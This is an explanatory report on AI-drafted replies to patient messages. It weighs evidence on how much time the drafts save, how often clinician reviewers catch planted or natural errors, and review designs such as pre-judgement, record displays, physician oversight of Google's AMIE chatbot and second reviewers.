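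Selection may not be the only cause. Clinicians who like drafts may also be quicker with software in general. Patients also sent more messages each year, so Columbia's turnaround time might have increased without the tool.

Even if drafts caused the whole 29.5% reduction, it would apply only to replies that used them. If clinicians at Columbia used drafts for 20% of replies, as at Stanford, the average reduction across all replies would be about 6%, and less after counting the time they spent reading drafts they didn't use.

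A fairer test would withhold drafts from a random half of eligible messages, then compare the time clinicians spent on all replies in each half, whether or not they used a draft. The San Diego trial comes closest. It randomized which volunteers got the tool first, counted all their replies, including those written without a draft, and found no clear time saving.

Faster turnaround also doesn't necessarily mean less work. If turnaround runs from the patient's message to the reply, a doctor who answers at nine in the evening instead of nine the next morning cuts it by 12 hours but may save no effort. Something like this seems to have happened at Columbia, where using a draft raised the share of replies sent after hours by 4.5 percentage points for messages that arrived outside working hours. For daytime questions about test results, it lowered that share by 3.7 points, and overall, after-hours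 work didn't change significantly. Yesil suggests that ready-made drafts make it easier to answer from home in the evening, but notes that the after-hours results changed with the definition of working hours.

### Which edits take the most time

Editing time depends on what the clinician has to change. *Physician edits to artificial intelligence (AI)-generated messages to patients* (Xi, 2026) summarizes a study by Poursoltan and colleagues, who found that physicians spent the most time per message on those involving clinical interpretation. Scheduling edits took the most time in total because they were so frequent.

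Suppose a physician makes 10 edits to clinical interpretation in a week, at two minutes each, and 60 edits to scheduling details, at 30 seconds each. The scheduling edits take 30 minutes in total and the interpretation edits take 20, even though each interpretation edit takes four times as long.

A clinic that wants to save time should start with scheduling. The drafting model might get more appointment details right if it had the clinic's calendar and booking rules, and patients would be no less protected if physicians stopped having to correct appointment times. But physicians use the two minutes spent on interpretation to decide what a test result means for the patient, and a tool that cuts this to 20 seconds may save time only because the physician thinks less.

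### The Dartmouth editing measure

Researchers can also estimate how much editing an AI's draft would need without timing anyone, by comparing it with the reply a clinician wrote to the same message. Seegmiller and colleagues did this at Dartmouth with software that splits the clinician's reply into sentences and uses a small language model to find matching content in the draft. The software counts matching content as text the clinician could have kept, content found only in the reply as text the clinician would have had to add, and content found only in the draft as text to delete.

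Daniel, the patient on warfarin with a sore knee, makes a short example. Suppose his clinician would have written:

*I'm sorry your knee hurts. Acetaminophen is the safer choice with your warfarin. Is the knee swollen or warm? Did you fall on it?*

The AI's draft reads:

*I'm sorry to hear about your knee. Take ibuprofen three times a day with food. Rest it for a few days. An ice pack may help. Let us know if it doesn't improve.*

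Only the sympathy matches. The clinician has to add three sentences and delete four. With *M* matches, *A* additions and *D* deletions, the score is

2*M* / (2*M* + *A* + *D*)

which here is 2 / (2 + 3 + 4), or 22%. The researchers read this as the share of editing the draft would save, assuming that an addition and a deletion take equal effort. In practice, deleting the ice pack takes a second, while thinking to ask about a fall takes longer.

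The score also ignores danger. Deleting the ibuprofen counts the same as deleting the ice pack.

The two best systems in the Dartmouth tests scored 25% and 26%. One was Gemini 2.5 Pro with instructions listing the kinds of content clinicians include, and the other was a much smaller model that the team had trained on clinicians' preferences. Three clinicians also answered the same 40 messages, and when the researchers treated one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the average score was 24%. So although 26% is a low score, a draft that earns it can be about as close to what the reviewer wanted as a competent colleague's reply would be.

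Clinicians agreed much more on the general kinds of content a reply should have, with a score of 62%, but only 6% on backup plans, such as what to do if symptoms get worse. Some clinicians told the researchers that such plans burden patients more than they help. One reviewer will therefore delete a warning about worsening symptoms that another would have added if the draft had left it out. The Dartmouth team concludes that drafts have to adapt to individual clinicians. This may well save time, but it could also train the AI to leave out the warnings that a particular clinician tends to forget.

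The drafts differed most from clinicians' replies in how often they asked questions. The table shows the share of replies with each kind of content, averaged over three test sets. "Plain" drafts come from models given minimal instructions, and "trained" drafts come from models the team had trained on clinicians' preferences.

| Content | Clinicians | Plain drafts | Trained drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
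| Questions about symptoms | 36% | 2% | 29% |
| Questions about medication | 30% | 5% | 20% |
| A medical assessment | 34% | 89% | 28% |
| A treatment plan | 19% | 82% | 31% |

The plain drafts gave explanations and advice in cases where clinicians often asked a question first. Dartmouth's *AI Mistakes Can Cost Doctors Time When Writing to Patients* describes a 32-year-old woman on a drug for acid reflux who complained of constant nausea. The AI suggested telling her that the medication might require some changes to her diet. A physician replaced that with a question about whether she might be pregnant. Such edits are quick to type, but the reviewer has to set aside the draft's advice and think about the patient afresh.

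Busy clinicians may ask fewer questions than the table suggests. In two of the three test sets, the replies came from paid experts, who wrote without the usual time pressure and had a list of content to consider that included questions. Even so, Lee and colleagues found the same weakness in Ohio State's drafts.

The press reported this comparison of texts as a finding about time. Shryock (2026), in *AI can sound like a doctor. It can't always think like one*, wrote that a study of 146,000 messages had found that drafts "often create more editing work than they save". Patient Care Online (2026) made the weaker claim that drafts "could add editing work" in some cases. The confusion began with the university's own announcement, which says the researchers believe physicians may spend longer editing replies than writing them, but lists measuring actual editing time as future work.

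The team used about 144,000 conversations to train models and tested the drafts on sets of 300, 100 and 300 messages. Nobody at Dartmouth edited these drafts for real patients, because the hospital system hadn't adopted AI drafting tools.

In Dartmouth's announcement, Tim Burdick, a family physician on the team, says colleagues tell him that drafts save about 25% of their time on shorter messages. He guesses that the benefit will be substantial once clinicians need to edit less than 30% of a draft. Both figures are plausible estimates, not measurements. He also says that better drafts could save a busy clinician an hour or two a day. That seems too high for most clinicians, since Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues cite research putting total inbox time at about 50 minutes a day.

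### When careful checking uses up the saving

None of these studies required clinicians to check each draft against the patient's record, and the logs can't show how often they did. In San Diego and at Stanford, the software measured reading time from when the clinician last opened the message. If a nurse read Daniel's message, looked up his medications and then reopened the message, the recorded reading time would leave out the first reading and the lookup.

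Suppose that checking a draft's facts against the record takes one extra minute, though the true figure will vary with the record and the question. That minute covers only the checking that the draft adds, since clinicians who write their own replies also consult the record. The table shows the effect for a clinician who sends 20 replies a day, using the Dutch median of 157 seconds as the average time to write a reply from scratch.

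| How the clinician works | Per reply | 20 replies |
|---|---|---|
| Writes from scratch | 157 seconds | 52 minutes |
| Uses drafts, saving 4 seconds (Groningen) | 153 seconds | 51 minutes |
| Uses drafts, saving 20 seconds (New York) | 137 seconds | 46 minutes |
| Saves 20 seconds, then checks the record | 197 seconds | 66 minutes |
| Saves 4 seconds, then checks the record | 213 seconds | 71 minutes |

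With the New York saving, the clinician gains about seven minutes a day by reading drafts in the usual way and loses about 13 by checking every one. The clinician would break even by checking one draft in three, or one in 15 with the Dutch saving.

Checking every draft also finds few errors for the effort. In the invented clinic used earlier to rank errors, 6 drafts in 1,000 gave a drug or dose that didn't match the record. Spending one minute on each of the 1,000 drafts takes nearly 17 hours, or almost three hours per error, even if the check catches all 6. If 200 of the drafts mention a drug, including all 6 with the error, checking only those takes 3 hours and 20 minutes, or about 33 minutes per error.

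Whether the clinic still saves time depends on which trial it resembles. At the New York trial's rate, it would save about five and a half hours over 1,000 replies and still be more than two hours ahead after its 200 checks. At the Dutch trial's rate, it would save just over one hour, and the checks would leave it more than two hours behind. Looking up a drug won't reveal a missing question or warning, and neither total includes the time to notice one.

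A clinic that wants its reviewers to make these checks should staff the queue as if drafts saved no time. If managers instead fill the 20 seconds saved with more visits or messages, reviewers will have to cut a step, and the easiest one to cut is opening the record.

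## Whether reviewers catch the errors that matter

A reviewer with time to open every record still has to notice what is wrong with the draft. Logs from a live inbox can't show how often reviewers notice errors, because nobody has marked which drafts were faulty. Researchers can measure this by planting errors in drafts beforehand and counting how many the reviewers miss.

### Twenty physicians and four planted errors

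In 2025, Joshua Biro and colleagues published the most direct test. They gave 20 primary care physicians in the Baltimore and Washington area 18 simulated patient messages, each with an AI draft to edit and send. Four drafts contained errors. Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* lists them as a typo in a drug's name, outdated advice on Covid vaccination, a failure to recognize urgent signs of a possible blood clot, and a reply about stomach viruses when a child had textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a potentially fatal build-up of acid.

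The PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses* reports that 20 physicians missed two-thirds of the four faulty drafts on average. Each error was missed by at least 13 physicians, and one physician fixed all four.

Between 35% and 45% of the physicians sent each faulty draft unedited. At least 65% missed each error, so at least 20% must have edited the draft but left the error in. A clinic that assumes edited drafts have been checked would count these edited drafts as successful reviews.

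Each of the four errors got past roughly 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians. The similarity is a little surprising, because recognizing a blood clot takes clinical judgement, whereas noticing a misspelled drug name only requires reading the words. Some of the misses were therefore probably due to inattention.

In a survey afterwards, 95% of the physicians called the drafts helpful, 90% said they trusted them and 75% said they were safe to use. But at least 14 of the 15 physicians who called the drafts safe had just sent one that contained an error.

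The one-third figure is a rough estimate because it comes from only 80 decisions, with 20 physicians each reviewing four errors. If those decisions were all independent, the plausible range for the catch rate would be about 24% to 45%. The actual range is wider because one careless physician could miss all four errors. The catch rate might also have been different with four different errors.

The artificial setting could have biased the result in either direction. The physicians may have taken less care than usual because no real patient was at risk and they didn't know the people supposedly writing. But 22% of the drafts were faulty, far above the rate of dangerous errors expected in a working queue, which should have made errors easier to catch. One third is the best estimate available, but a clinic's own rate will probably differ.

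### Edited replies that resemble the draft

*The effect of using a large language model* (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024) is an older study of how a draft affects the reply as a whole. In 2023, GPT-4 wrote 100 scenarios in which a patient with cancer asks about a symptom, and an oncologist corrected them for realism. Six radiation oncologists in Boston each answered 26 messages on their own, then edited GPT-4's drafts for the same messages. The study used an early GPT-4, so its error rates are dated.

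In 11 of 156 ratings (7.1%), the oncologists judged that the draft risked severe harm if sent unedited, and in one (0.6%) that it risked death. These are shares of ratings, though they are often quoted as shares of drafts. Because 56 of the drafts were rated by two oncologists, the 11 ratings may cover as few as six drafts. Most of the dangerous drafts misjudged how urgent the problem was or failed to convey it, and errors of medical fact were less of a problem. The draft to Ruth about her puffy lips and her refill has the same fault.

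The oncologists' replies averaged 34 words when they wrote without a draft. GPT-4's drafts averaged 169 words, and the edited replies 160. The content of the edited replies was also much closer to the drafts than to what the same oncologists had written alone. The drafts told patients to come in, urgently or not, less often than the oncologists' own replies did, and they more often gave long explanations and self-care advice.

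The oncologists' agreement on clinical content also rose, from 0.10 when they wrote alone to 0.52 when they edited a draft, where 1 is full agreement. The drafts may have reminded them of things worth saying, but the oncologists may also have adopted GPT-4's assessment of the patient instead of giving their own. The letter reports no harm ratings for the edited replies, so the oncologists may have fixed the dangerous sentences and kept the rest. It does show that reviewed drafts differ in content, not just grammar, from replies clinicians write themselves.

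### Starting from someone else's answer

People tend to stay close to the first answer they see, which psychologists call anchoring. The clearest measurement comes from a mammography experiment that *Augmentation or erosion* (Sánchez, 2026) reviews in detail. Researchers asked 27 radiologists to grade 50 mammograms with suggestions that the radiologists believed came from a new AI. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust. Of the next 40, 12 were wrong.

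| Radiologists | Correct grades, right suggestion | Correct grades, wrong suggestion |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Experience helped, but even the most experienced group got fewer than half of the readings right when the AI's suggestion was wrong. Sánchez warns against assuming the effect would be the same size in practice, because the AI was fake, its error rate was unusually high and the readings had no consequences.

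Wrong advice can mislead physicians even when they don't think it came from an AI. Sánchez cites another experiment in which the same wrong advice reduced physicians' accuracy about equally whether they thought it came from an AI or a human expert. The Boston oncologists didn't know who had written the drafts, and in 31% of cases they thought a person had written GPT-4's text, according to Mass General Brigham.

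Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026), in *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, separated the errors an AI causes from those physicians would have made anyway. They had 46 physicians, nearly all practising dermatologists, each answer 16 questions about skin disease. After each answer, the physician saw an AI's answer with its sources and could change their own. Overall, accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%.

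The AI was wrong in 92 of the 736 decisions (calculated from the published counts). The physicians were right in 48 of those 92 (52%) before seeing the AI's answer and in 31 (34%) after. Of the 61 wrong final answers, 44 (72%) had nothing to do with the AI, because the physician's first answer was already wrong. The wrong advice added the other 17. The 34% is close to the one-third catch rate in Biro's simulation, but that may be a coincidence, since answering multiple-choice questions about skin is a different task from answering messages.

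When the physicians were right and the AI was wrong, they kept their answer in 23 of 25 cases if no source seemed to them to support the AI, but in only 8 of 23 if one did. A draft that cites the patient's chart or a guideline may therefore be harder to correct when it is wrong. These physicians had also committed to an answer before seeing the AI's. A reviewer in a message queue usually sees the draft first, which probably makes anchoring worse.

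Physicians trained in AI can still be misled by its errors. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI worked through six cases with a language model's suggestions. Those who received deliberately wrong suggestions in three of the cases reasoned less accurately than the others. The trial had no untrained group, so the course may still have helped.

Reviewers also seem to hold drafts to a lower standard than their own writing. Sharma, Ramjee and colleagues (2025), in *Editing with AI*, asked nine eye surgeons in India to answer common questions about cataract surgery. When the surgeons had GPT-4o drafts to edit, they changed only 34 of 144. One draft said that patients could wash their hair a week after the operation. A surgeon who would have told them two weeks left it unchanged, explaining, "I didn't edit this as it's not completely wrong." A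 reviewer removes what they think is wrong instead of writing what they think is best, so advice that falls between the two goes out under their name.

### When errors are rare

Reviewers become worse at finding errors when errors are rare. *The optimal use of computer aided detection to find low prevalence cancers* describes a laboratory experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which people searched pictures for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the pictures contained one, 16% when one in ten did, and 30% when one in a hundred did.

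The same thing happens to experts at work. Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary workload of a hospital's screening service, spread over nine months so that cancer stayed rare. Six radiologists later read the same 100 images in a single session, where half showed cancer. Radiologists missed a much higher share of the cancers in ordinary work than in that session, and the difficulty of the images can't explain the difference because both sets were the same.

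Searching an image isn't the same as reading a reply, but the effect probably runs in the same direction, though its size may differ. Biro's team suspected that a run of sound drafts had made their physicians less vigilant, even though the team had put an error in more than one draft in five. In a clinic where one draft in 100 is dangerous, the catch rate could well be lower than in their study.

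Trust in the AI probably adds to this. In the Romanian hospital survey *Trusted but Not Fully Verified*, regular users of generative AI said they checked about 70% of its documents line by line, and those who trusted it more checked less. Nearly two-thirds of these users had already met an error that could have affected a patient's care. Seeing an AI make mistakes may not change this habit quickly. In *Doctors vs. Algorithms*, Vinas, Blanco and Matute (2026) gave physicians an AI that sorted fictitious patients wrongly, and the physicians struggled to learn that it was wrong even with feedback on each patient. Reviewers of portal messages seldom get any feedback, because a patient who took bad advice may never mention it or may go to another hospital.

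### When the error is something missing

When the AI omits something, the reviewer has nothing to disagree with. Sánchez describes an eye-tracking study in which ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. For cancers the AI failed to mark, their median sensitivity was 71% without the prompts and 39% with them. The readers seem to have assumed that unmarked areas were clear. The sample was small, and the researchers had deliberately included an unusually high number of cases that the AI got wrong.

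An older trial, *Efficacy of Artificial-Intelligence-Driven Differential-Diagnosis List on the Diagnostic Accuracy of Physicians*, found weaker evidence of the same effect. When the AI's list of possible diagnoses left out the right one, physicians with the list were correct in 30.7% of cases and physicians without it in 38.6%. With 88 answers in each group, the gap could easily be due to chance.

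*Large Language Model Assistant for Emergency Department Discharge Documentation* audited 50 AI drafts of discharge notes and found one invention, a splint and dressing that nobody had applied. Five of six physicians removed it, and the least experienced left it in. The audit also found six omissions. When the same six physicians wrote those notes by hand, they left out the same item as the AI draft in 21 of 36 notes.

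The researchers take this to mean that the missing items weren't very important, and they may be right. But the finding also suggests that omissions can survive review for a reason unrelated to automation bias. Reviewers can only add what they would have thought of themselves. If they wouldn't have asked Ruth about her breathing in their own reply, they won't notice that the question is missing from the draft. The Stanford data described earlier offer weak support for this explanation, since missed escalations were slightly more common in the drafts clinicians used.

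### Where review has worked better

Clinicians use AI drafts selectively. They leave most unused, and Hu and colleagues note that San Diego's physicians made substantive edits to others. Several studies outside messaging also found that reviewers did well.

The largest study is a trial of a chatbot that interviewed patients before they saw a specialist at two hospitals in western China. Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, randomly assigned 2,069 patients to use the chatbot or not. For patients who used it, the specialist got a report with suggested diagnoses and tests, and spent an average of 15 seconds on it. Software trained to distinguish the 111 specialists' notes on chatbot patients from their other notes did little better than chance, which suggests that the specialists weren't copying from the reports.

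This is good evidence against wholesale copying. It is weaker evidence about rare errors, because comparing hundreds of notes would not reveal a single mistaken diagnosis that a doctor carried over from the report. The specialists also talked to every patient after reading the report.

Pathologists resisted wrong advice well in *A Clinically Validated Foundation Model for Comprehensive Lung Pathology Interpretation* (2026). The AI's prediction was wrong in 120 of 5,264 readings, and only 12 readings met the study's strict definition of harm from adopting a wrong prediction. In *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, cardiologists mostly spotted the AI's inventions, and doctor and AI together made fewer errors overall. (Cardiologists also supplied the count of inventions, so one that they all overlooked wouldn't appear in it.)

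Reviewers' results with older technology are mixed, but they caught more than one in three errors. *Black Box Warning* cites a study in which clinicians accepted a machine's wrong reading of atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, in a quarter of cases. A tenth of the cases led to unnecessary drugs. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%.

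A likely reason for the difference is that these reviewers had something to compare the AI's output with. The specialist had the patient in the room, the pathologist had the slide, and whoever checks a dictated note can compare it with what the speaker said. A reviewer of Daniel's draft would catch the ibuprofen by opening his medication list, which is one click away. Ruth's reviewer has only three sentences from her, and the most important fact, whether she can breathe normally, isn't written down anywhere.

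### How many harmful errors get through

Suppose a health system's AI writes 10,000 drafts, 100 of them (1%) contain a harmful error, and clinicians send every draft, with or without edits. At the catch rate in Biro's simulation, reviewers correct about 33 of the harmful drafts and about 67 reach patients, a residual error rate of 0.67%.

The 1% is a round number chosen for the example, and the one third could be far from the true figure for any particular clinic. The table shows how many harmful errors reach patients under other assumptions.

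| Harmful drafts in 10,000 | Catch rate 20% | 33% | 60% | 90% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 300 | 240 | 200 | 120 | 30 |
| 100 | 80 | 67 | 40 | 10 |
| 10 | 8 | 7 | 4 | 1 |

Improving the drafts can prevent more harm than improving the reviewers. Suppose reviewers catch a third of harmful drafts, so 67 out of 100 get through. If a new model cuts the number of harmful drafts from 100 to 10, only 10 would get through even if reviewers stopped reading altogether. It is worrying that reviewers become less vigilant as errors get rarer, but an improvement this large outweighs that loss. With a smaller improvement, patients could end up slightly worse off. If the new model cut harmful drafts only to 80, and reviewers then caught 10% of them instead of a third, 72 would get through.

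A single catch rate also doesn't show which kinds of errors get through. Suppose that 75 of the 100 harmful errors are omissions, roughly the share that Wu and colleagues found among severe errors, and that reviewers catch 20% of omissions and 80% of the other, visible errors. They would catch 15 omissions and 20 visible errors, for an overall rate of 35%, about the same as the physicians in Biro's study. Of the 65 errors they miss, 60 would be omissions. Raising the catch rate for omissions to 40% would spare 15 more patients a harmful reply, while halving the number of missed visible errors would spare two or three.

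Low use of drafts changes the calculation again. If clinicians use a fifth of the drafts and errors are spread evenly, they start from only 20 of the 100 harmful drafts and miss the errors in about 13. The other 80 are discarded, whether or not anyone noticed the errors. Biro's physicians could presumably also rewrite a draft from scratch, so the one-third catch rate may already include some errors that were removed without being noticed. But clinicians write their own replies to many of the messages whose drafts they discard, and they make mistakes too.

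### Replies written without AI

Sixty-seven harmful replies in 10,000 would be an improvement if clinicians working alone send 100, and a serious problem if they send 20. Biro's simulation doesn't provide that comparison, because all 20 physicians worked from AI drafts. Some of them might have mistaken the child's ketoacidosis for a stomach bug even without a draft.

The small studies that include unaided replies mostly favour the AI. In the cataract study, each question got one answer written from scratch, one edited from a draft, and one that a surgeon revised by telling the AI what to change. Other surgeons rated the answers without knowing how each was written. Sharma and colleagues counted 14 harmful ratings for the answers written from scratch, 7 for the edited drafts and 5 for the drafts revised by instruction.

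Length explains at least part of this. The surgeons' own answers averaged 90 characters, about one sentence, while the edited drafts averaged 335. A one-sentence answer has less room for warnings, and the surgeons might have written more to a patient they knew. The questions were also general enough to answer without a patient's record, so the AI had little chance to make the kind of mistake it makes with Daniel.

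*Evaluating Frontline Health Workers' Responses to Patient Inquiries* (Munnee, Malumi and colleagues, 2026) found the same pattern in Lagos. Thirty-six doctors, nurses and community health workers answered 15 questions about topics such as pregnancy and contraception, first alone and then with ChatGPT-3.5, an already old model. Four clinicians rated the assisted answers higher on every measure, including safety, though practice from the first round may have contributed. An average safety score can also rise while a rare dangerous error becomes more common, if most answers get a little better.

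Physicians working alone make harmful omissions. Wu and colleagues had ten internists work through 30 of the study's cases with internet searches and reference works but no AI. On safety, the internists scored 9.7 percentage points below the best AI model and 19.2 points above the weakest models. The study compared physicians alone with AI alone, so it doesn't show what happens when one edits the other's work. Combining them doesn't reliably match the better of the two. In a trial that Sánchez reviews, physicians with GPT-4 scored 76% on difficult diagnostic cases, physicians without it scored 74%, and GPT-4 by itself scored 92%. A reviewer can remove correct advice as well as let wrong advice through, and a catch rate measures only the second kind of failure.

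None of these studies counted harmful errors in the replies that clinicians ordinarily send to their own patients, and nobody appears to have published such a count. In breast screening, however, researchers have compared clinicians' work with and without AI. They randomly assigned about 106,000 women in Sweden to standard reading by two radiologists or to reading with AI support. Sánchez reports that the AI-supported readers found 6.4 cancers per 1,000 women, compared with 5.0 under standard reading, and that no more cancers came to light between screenings than in the standard group. Radiologists therefore did better with a real AI in practice, even though radiologists in the laboratory had made errors by following a fake one. Nobody seems to have run a comparable trial with reviewers of patient messages, so it is unknown whether they would also do better.

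To have the usual 80% chance of telling a rate of 67 harmful replies in 10,000 from a rate of 100, researchers would need about 12,000 replies written with drafts and 12,000 written without. At three minutes each, physicians would spend 1,200 hours reading them. They would also have to judge the replies without knowing which had started as drafts. That may be the hardest part, because they could guess from the length. In Boston, the edited replies were nearly five times as long as the ones the oncologists wrote alone.

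## Designing review so that it catches more

At UC San Diego, the reviewer's screen showed a finished draft and a button to start from it, so accepting the draft was the easiest option. A clinic could try to catch more errors by changing that screen, adding a second check or testing its reviewers. Much of the evidence for such changes comes from other fields. On patient messages, researchers have measured how well error checkers find errors, and have planted errors in simulated drafts to test whether reviewers catch them. The evidence for the other designs comes from dermatology, breast screening and simulated consultations.

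### Judging the message before seeing the draft

A reviewer who reads the draft first tends to ask only whether it is acceptable. The software could hide the draft until the reviewer has read the patient's message and chosen what it needs, such as a written answer, more information or a phone call, so that the judgement is more independent. Ruth's reviewer would ideally choose a call, and the software could then withhold the draft that promises her a refill.

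Reviewers who form their own judgment before seeing the AI's answer can still be swayed by it. In Chanda and colleagues' skin disease study, physicians answered each question before they saw the AI's answer, and its wrong answers still misled some of them. Because they all answered first, the study can't show whether seeing the AI's answer first would have misled more of them. The Boston oncologists had also answered the same messages themselves before they edited GPT-4's drafts, and their edited replies still resembled the drafts.

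It might help to keep the first judgement on the screen and ask for a reason if the reviewer departs from it. Choosing from a short menu might take five seconds, or 83 minutes per 1,000 messages. Writing a full reply first would probably protect patients better, but then the draft would save no time.

### Showing the record beside the draft

When a draft names a drug, such as Daniel's ibuprofen, software could show the patient's medications, allergies and recent kidney tests next to that sentence. In the earlier example, 200 of the 1,000 drafts mentioned a drug, and looking up the records took a minute each, or 3 hours and 20 minutes in total. If the display cut each check to ten seconds, the total would fall to about 33 minutes.

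The benefit depends on which entries the software shows. If it searches only for entries that support the draft, it might show a note about Daniel's knee and leave out the warfarin. Such a display could make review worse, because physicians in the study by Chanda and colleagues gave up correct answers much more often when a source seemed to support the AI's wrong answer. A safer design would always show the same few entries for a given type of claim, whether or not they fit the draft. Even this design would do little to help reviewers catch omissions.

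### Requiring an answer to one safety question

To catch omissions, the software could make the reviewer answer a question before sending the reply, such as "What is the most dangerous explanation for this message, and what rules it out?" Ruth's reviewer would have to write about swelling and her airway, and would find nothing in her message that rules out that danger. A box labelled "I have checked that this reply is safe" would be quicker, but reviewers would probably learn to tick it without thinking.

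There is little evidence for this. In two of Dartmouth's three test sets, clinicians had a list that reminded them to consider asking questions, and they asked far more questions than the plain AI drafts contained. But the study didn't test the list's effect.

Suppose the question takes ten seconds and raises the catch rate for omissions from 20% to 40%. If 10,000 drafts include 75 harmful omissions, reviewers would catch 15 more of them with about 28 extra hours of work, or nearly two hours each. If the question appeared only for the 3,000 messages that mention a symptom, and those included all 75 omissions, each additional catch would take 33 minutes.

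### Google's study of physician oversight

Even a reviewer who knows what to ask may not have the answer, which an AI could get by interviewing the patient before anyone drafts a reply. *Towards physician-centered oversight of conversational diagnostic AI* (Vedadi, Barrett and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a version of AMIE, Google's experimental medical chatbot. The AI took the patient's history, but its developers barred it from giving a diagnosis or treatment advice tailored to that patient. A separate AI component checked every reply and rewrote any that contained such advice.

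After the interview, the system wrote a clinical note with possible diagnoses and a plan, and drafted a message to the patient. A physician later reviewed and edited these, then either authorised the message or arranged a follow-up consultation. The review screen, which the team designed with ten outpatient physicians, put the interview transcript on the left, the note in the middle and the draft message on the right. This let the physician check the note against the patient's words without opening another window.

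Patient actors played 60 cases, half of them involving conditions that physician associates are expected to handle independently under British guidance. The actors went through each case once with the AI, once with an early-career primary care physician, and once with a nurse practitioner or physician assistant. Each human group had 20 clinicians, who followed the same ban on advice as the AI and wrote the same kinds of notes and messages.

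Another 20 physicians, with a median of 12 years' experience, then acted as overseers. They didn't know who had conducted each interview, and the researchers told them to act as if they were responsible for the patient. Independent physicians rated the results, and an AI grader scored the diagnoses.

| Share of the 60 cases | AI | Early-career physicians | Nurse practitioners and physician assistants |
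|---|---|---|---|
| Interview gave no individual advice | 90% | 72% | 92% |
| Overseer accepted the message, with or without edits | 93% | 80% | 93% |
| Top diagnosis correct (AI grader) | 82% | 53% | 63% |
| Overall quality after oversight rated favourably | 68% | 35% | 43% |
| Overseer's decision rated favourably | 50% | 40% | 28% |

Although the AI's cases were rated highest for overall quality, the independent physicians approved of the overseers' decisions in only 30 of the 60. The overseers had accepted 56 of the AI's messages, so the physicians didn't fully endorse the decision on at least 26 of the accepted ones. Their usual complaint was that the overseer hadn't edited the note properly.

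The overseers' edits also made the AI's list of possible diagnoses worse more often than better, with 13 cases worsened, 4 improved and 43 unchanged in quality. Their edits tended to improve the human groups' lists, which had more room for improvement.

The results on omissions were mixed. Overseers often added a missing escalation, whether the AI or a human had conducted the interview, so reviewers can notice omissions when they have a full history to read. But the study didn't report how many missing escalations they overlooked. The AI asked about only 64% of the warning signs that examiners considered important, though the human groups asked about fewer (40% and 52%). An interview like this would make it more likely that somebody asks Ruth about her breathing, but wouldn't guarantee it.

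Overseeing an AI case took about 40% less physician time than a full text consultation had taken in an earlier Google study. But text consultations are slow, so a clinic that now handles such cases with a short phone call might save no time. Reviewing the AI's notes took slightly longer than reviewing the clinicians' notes, probably because the AI's notes were wordier.

The comparison also put the human groups at a disadvantage because they had to interview by text and withhold advice, which they don't normally do. Vedadi and colleagues acknowledge that the study probably underestimates clinicians. The AI ran on Gemini 2.0 Flash, now an old model. The researchers didn't plant known errors for the overseers to find, so the study gives no catch rate.

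### Live supervision in a Boston clinic

Real patients used a newer version of AMIE in 2025 at a primary care practice of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center in Boston. The preprint *A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (Brodeur, Koshy and colleagues, 2026) describes the study. Patients typed their symptoms into a chat up to five days before an urgent care appointment. This time, the AI could suggest possible diagnoses to discuss at the visit. The patient's own clinician was supposed to get the transcript and a summary beforehand.

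One of seven internal medicine physicians watched each chat live on a shared screen. The supervisors had instructions to stop a chat under any of four conditions:

- an immediate concern that the patient might harm themselves or someone else
- significant distress caused by the AI
- a potential for clinical harm, in the supervisor's judgement
- a request from the patient to stop

After each chat, the supervisor spoke with the patient and could correct mistakes or add information.

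Of 114 patients who started a chat, 100 completed it, and 98 of those also attended their appointment. No supervisor stopped a chat, but the preprint lists three occasions when one spoke up. One supervisor asked about symptoms and ruled out a possible emergency. Another explained when the patient should seek emergency care. The third corrected the AI for describing a past operation as upcoming.

*The Lancet* published the study in October 2026, according to Google's announcement, *Study in The Lancet suggests AI could improve patient-physician relationships* (Schaekermann, 2026). The published counts are higher than the preprint's. Hits Radio's *Study says AI chatbots could safely help diagnose patients before GPs* reports that the AI made up information in one chat and that clinical information had to be added in five. Live Well News' *Google's AI chatbot took medical histories from 98 real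 patients* (2026) reports that up to six chats were corrected or supplemented, with "up to" presumably reflecting that the two counts might overlap. Six would be about 6% of the 98 patients.

Hits Radio reports that a doctor later rated another chat "somewhat harmful" because the AI had listed cancer as a possibility and made the patient anxious. The supervisor had let that chat continue. The instructions covered distress only if it was significant and the supervisor could see it.

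None of the 100 chats was stopped, but the true rate of stops could still be as high as about 3%. The clinic had also screened out people who needed emergency care, were pregnant or had a mental health complaint, so the study provides little evidence about the cases in which a supervisor matters most. Even after this screening, two patients revealed during the chat that they wanted help with a pregnancy-related or mental health problem, which the reason for the visit in their charts hadn't mentioned.

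The study had no unsupervised comparison group, and nobody measured how many mistakes the supervisors missed. Patients also knew that a doctor was watching, which may have changed what they typed. Victoria Tzortziou Brown, president of Britain's Royal College of GPs, told Hits Radio that the study can't show how safe the chatbot would be without such close oversight.

That oversight needs a physician for every patient, from the start of the chat to the conversation afterwards. Setting up the video call and screen sharing also caused trouble. Patients needed a computer, not a phone, and roughly 7% of those enrolled couldn't finish because of device problems. The patients' own clinicians completed 60 surveys. In 16 of them, the clinicians said they hadn't had a chance to read the transcript or summary before the visit. In three-quarters of the other 44, they said it was helpful.

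### Adding a second reviewer

If live supervision is too expensive, a clinic could have two people review the same draft at different times. Two reviewers who each catch a third of harmful drafts would together catch 56% if their misses were independent (1 − ⅔ × ⅔). The actual figure would probably be lower, because some errors are hard for everyone to catch.

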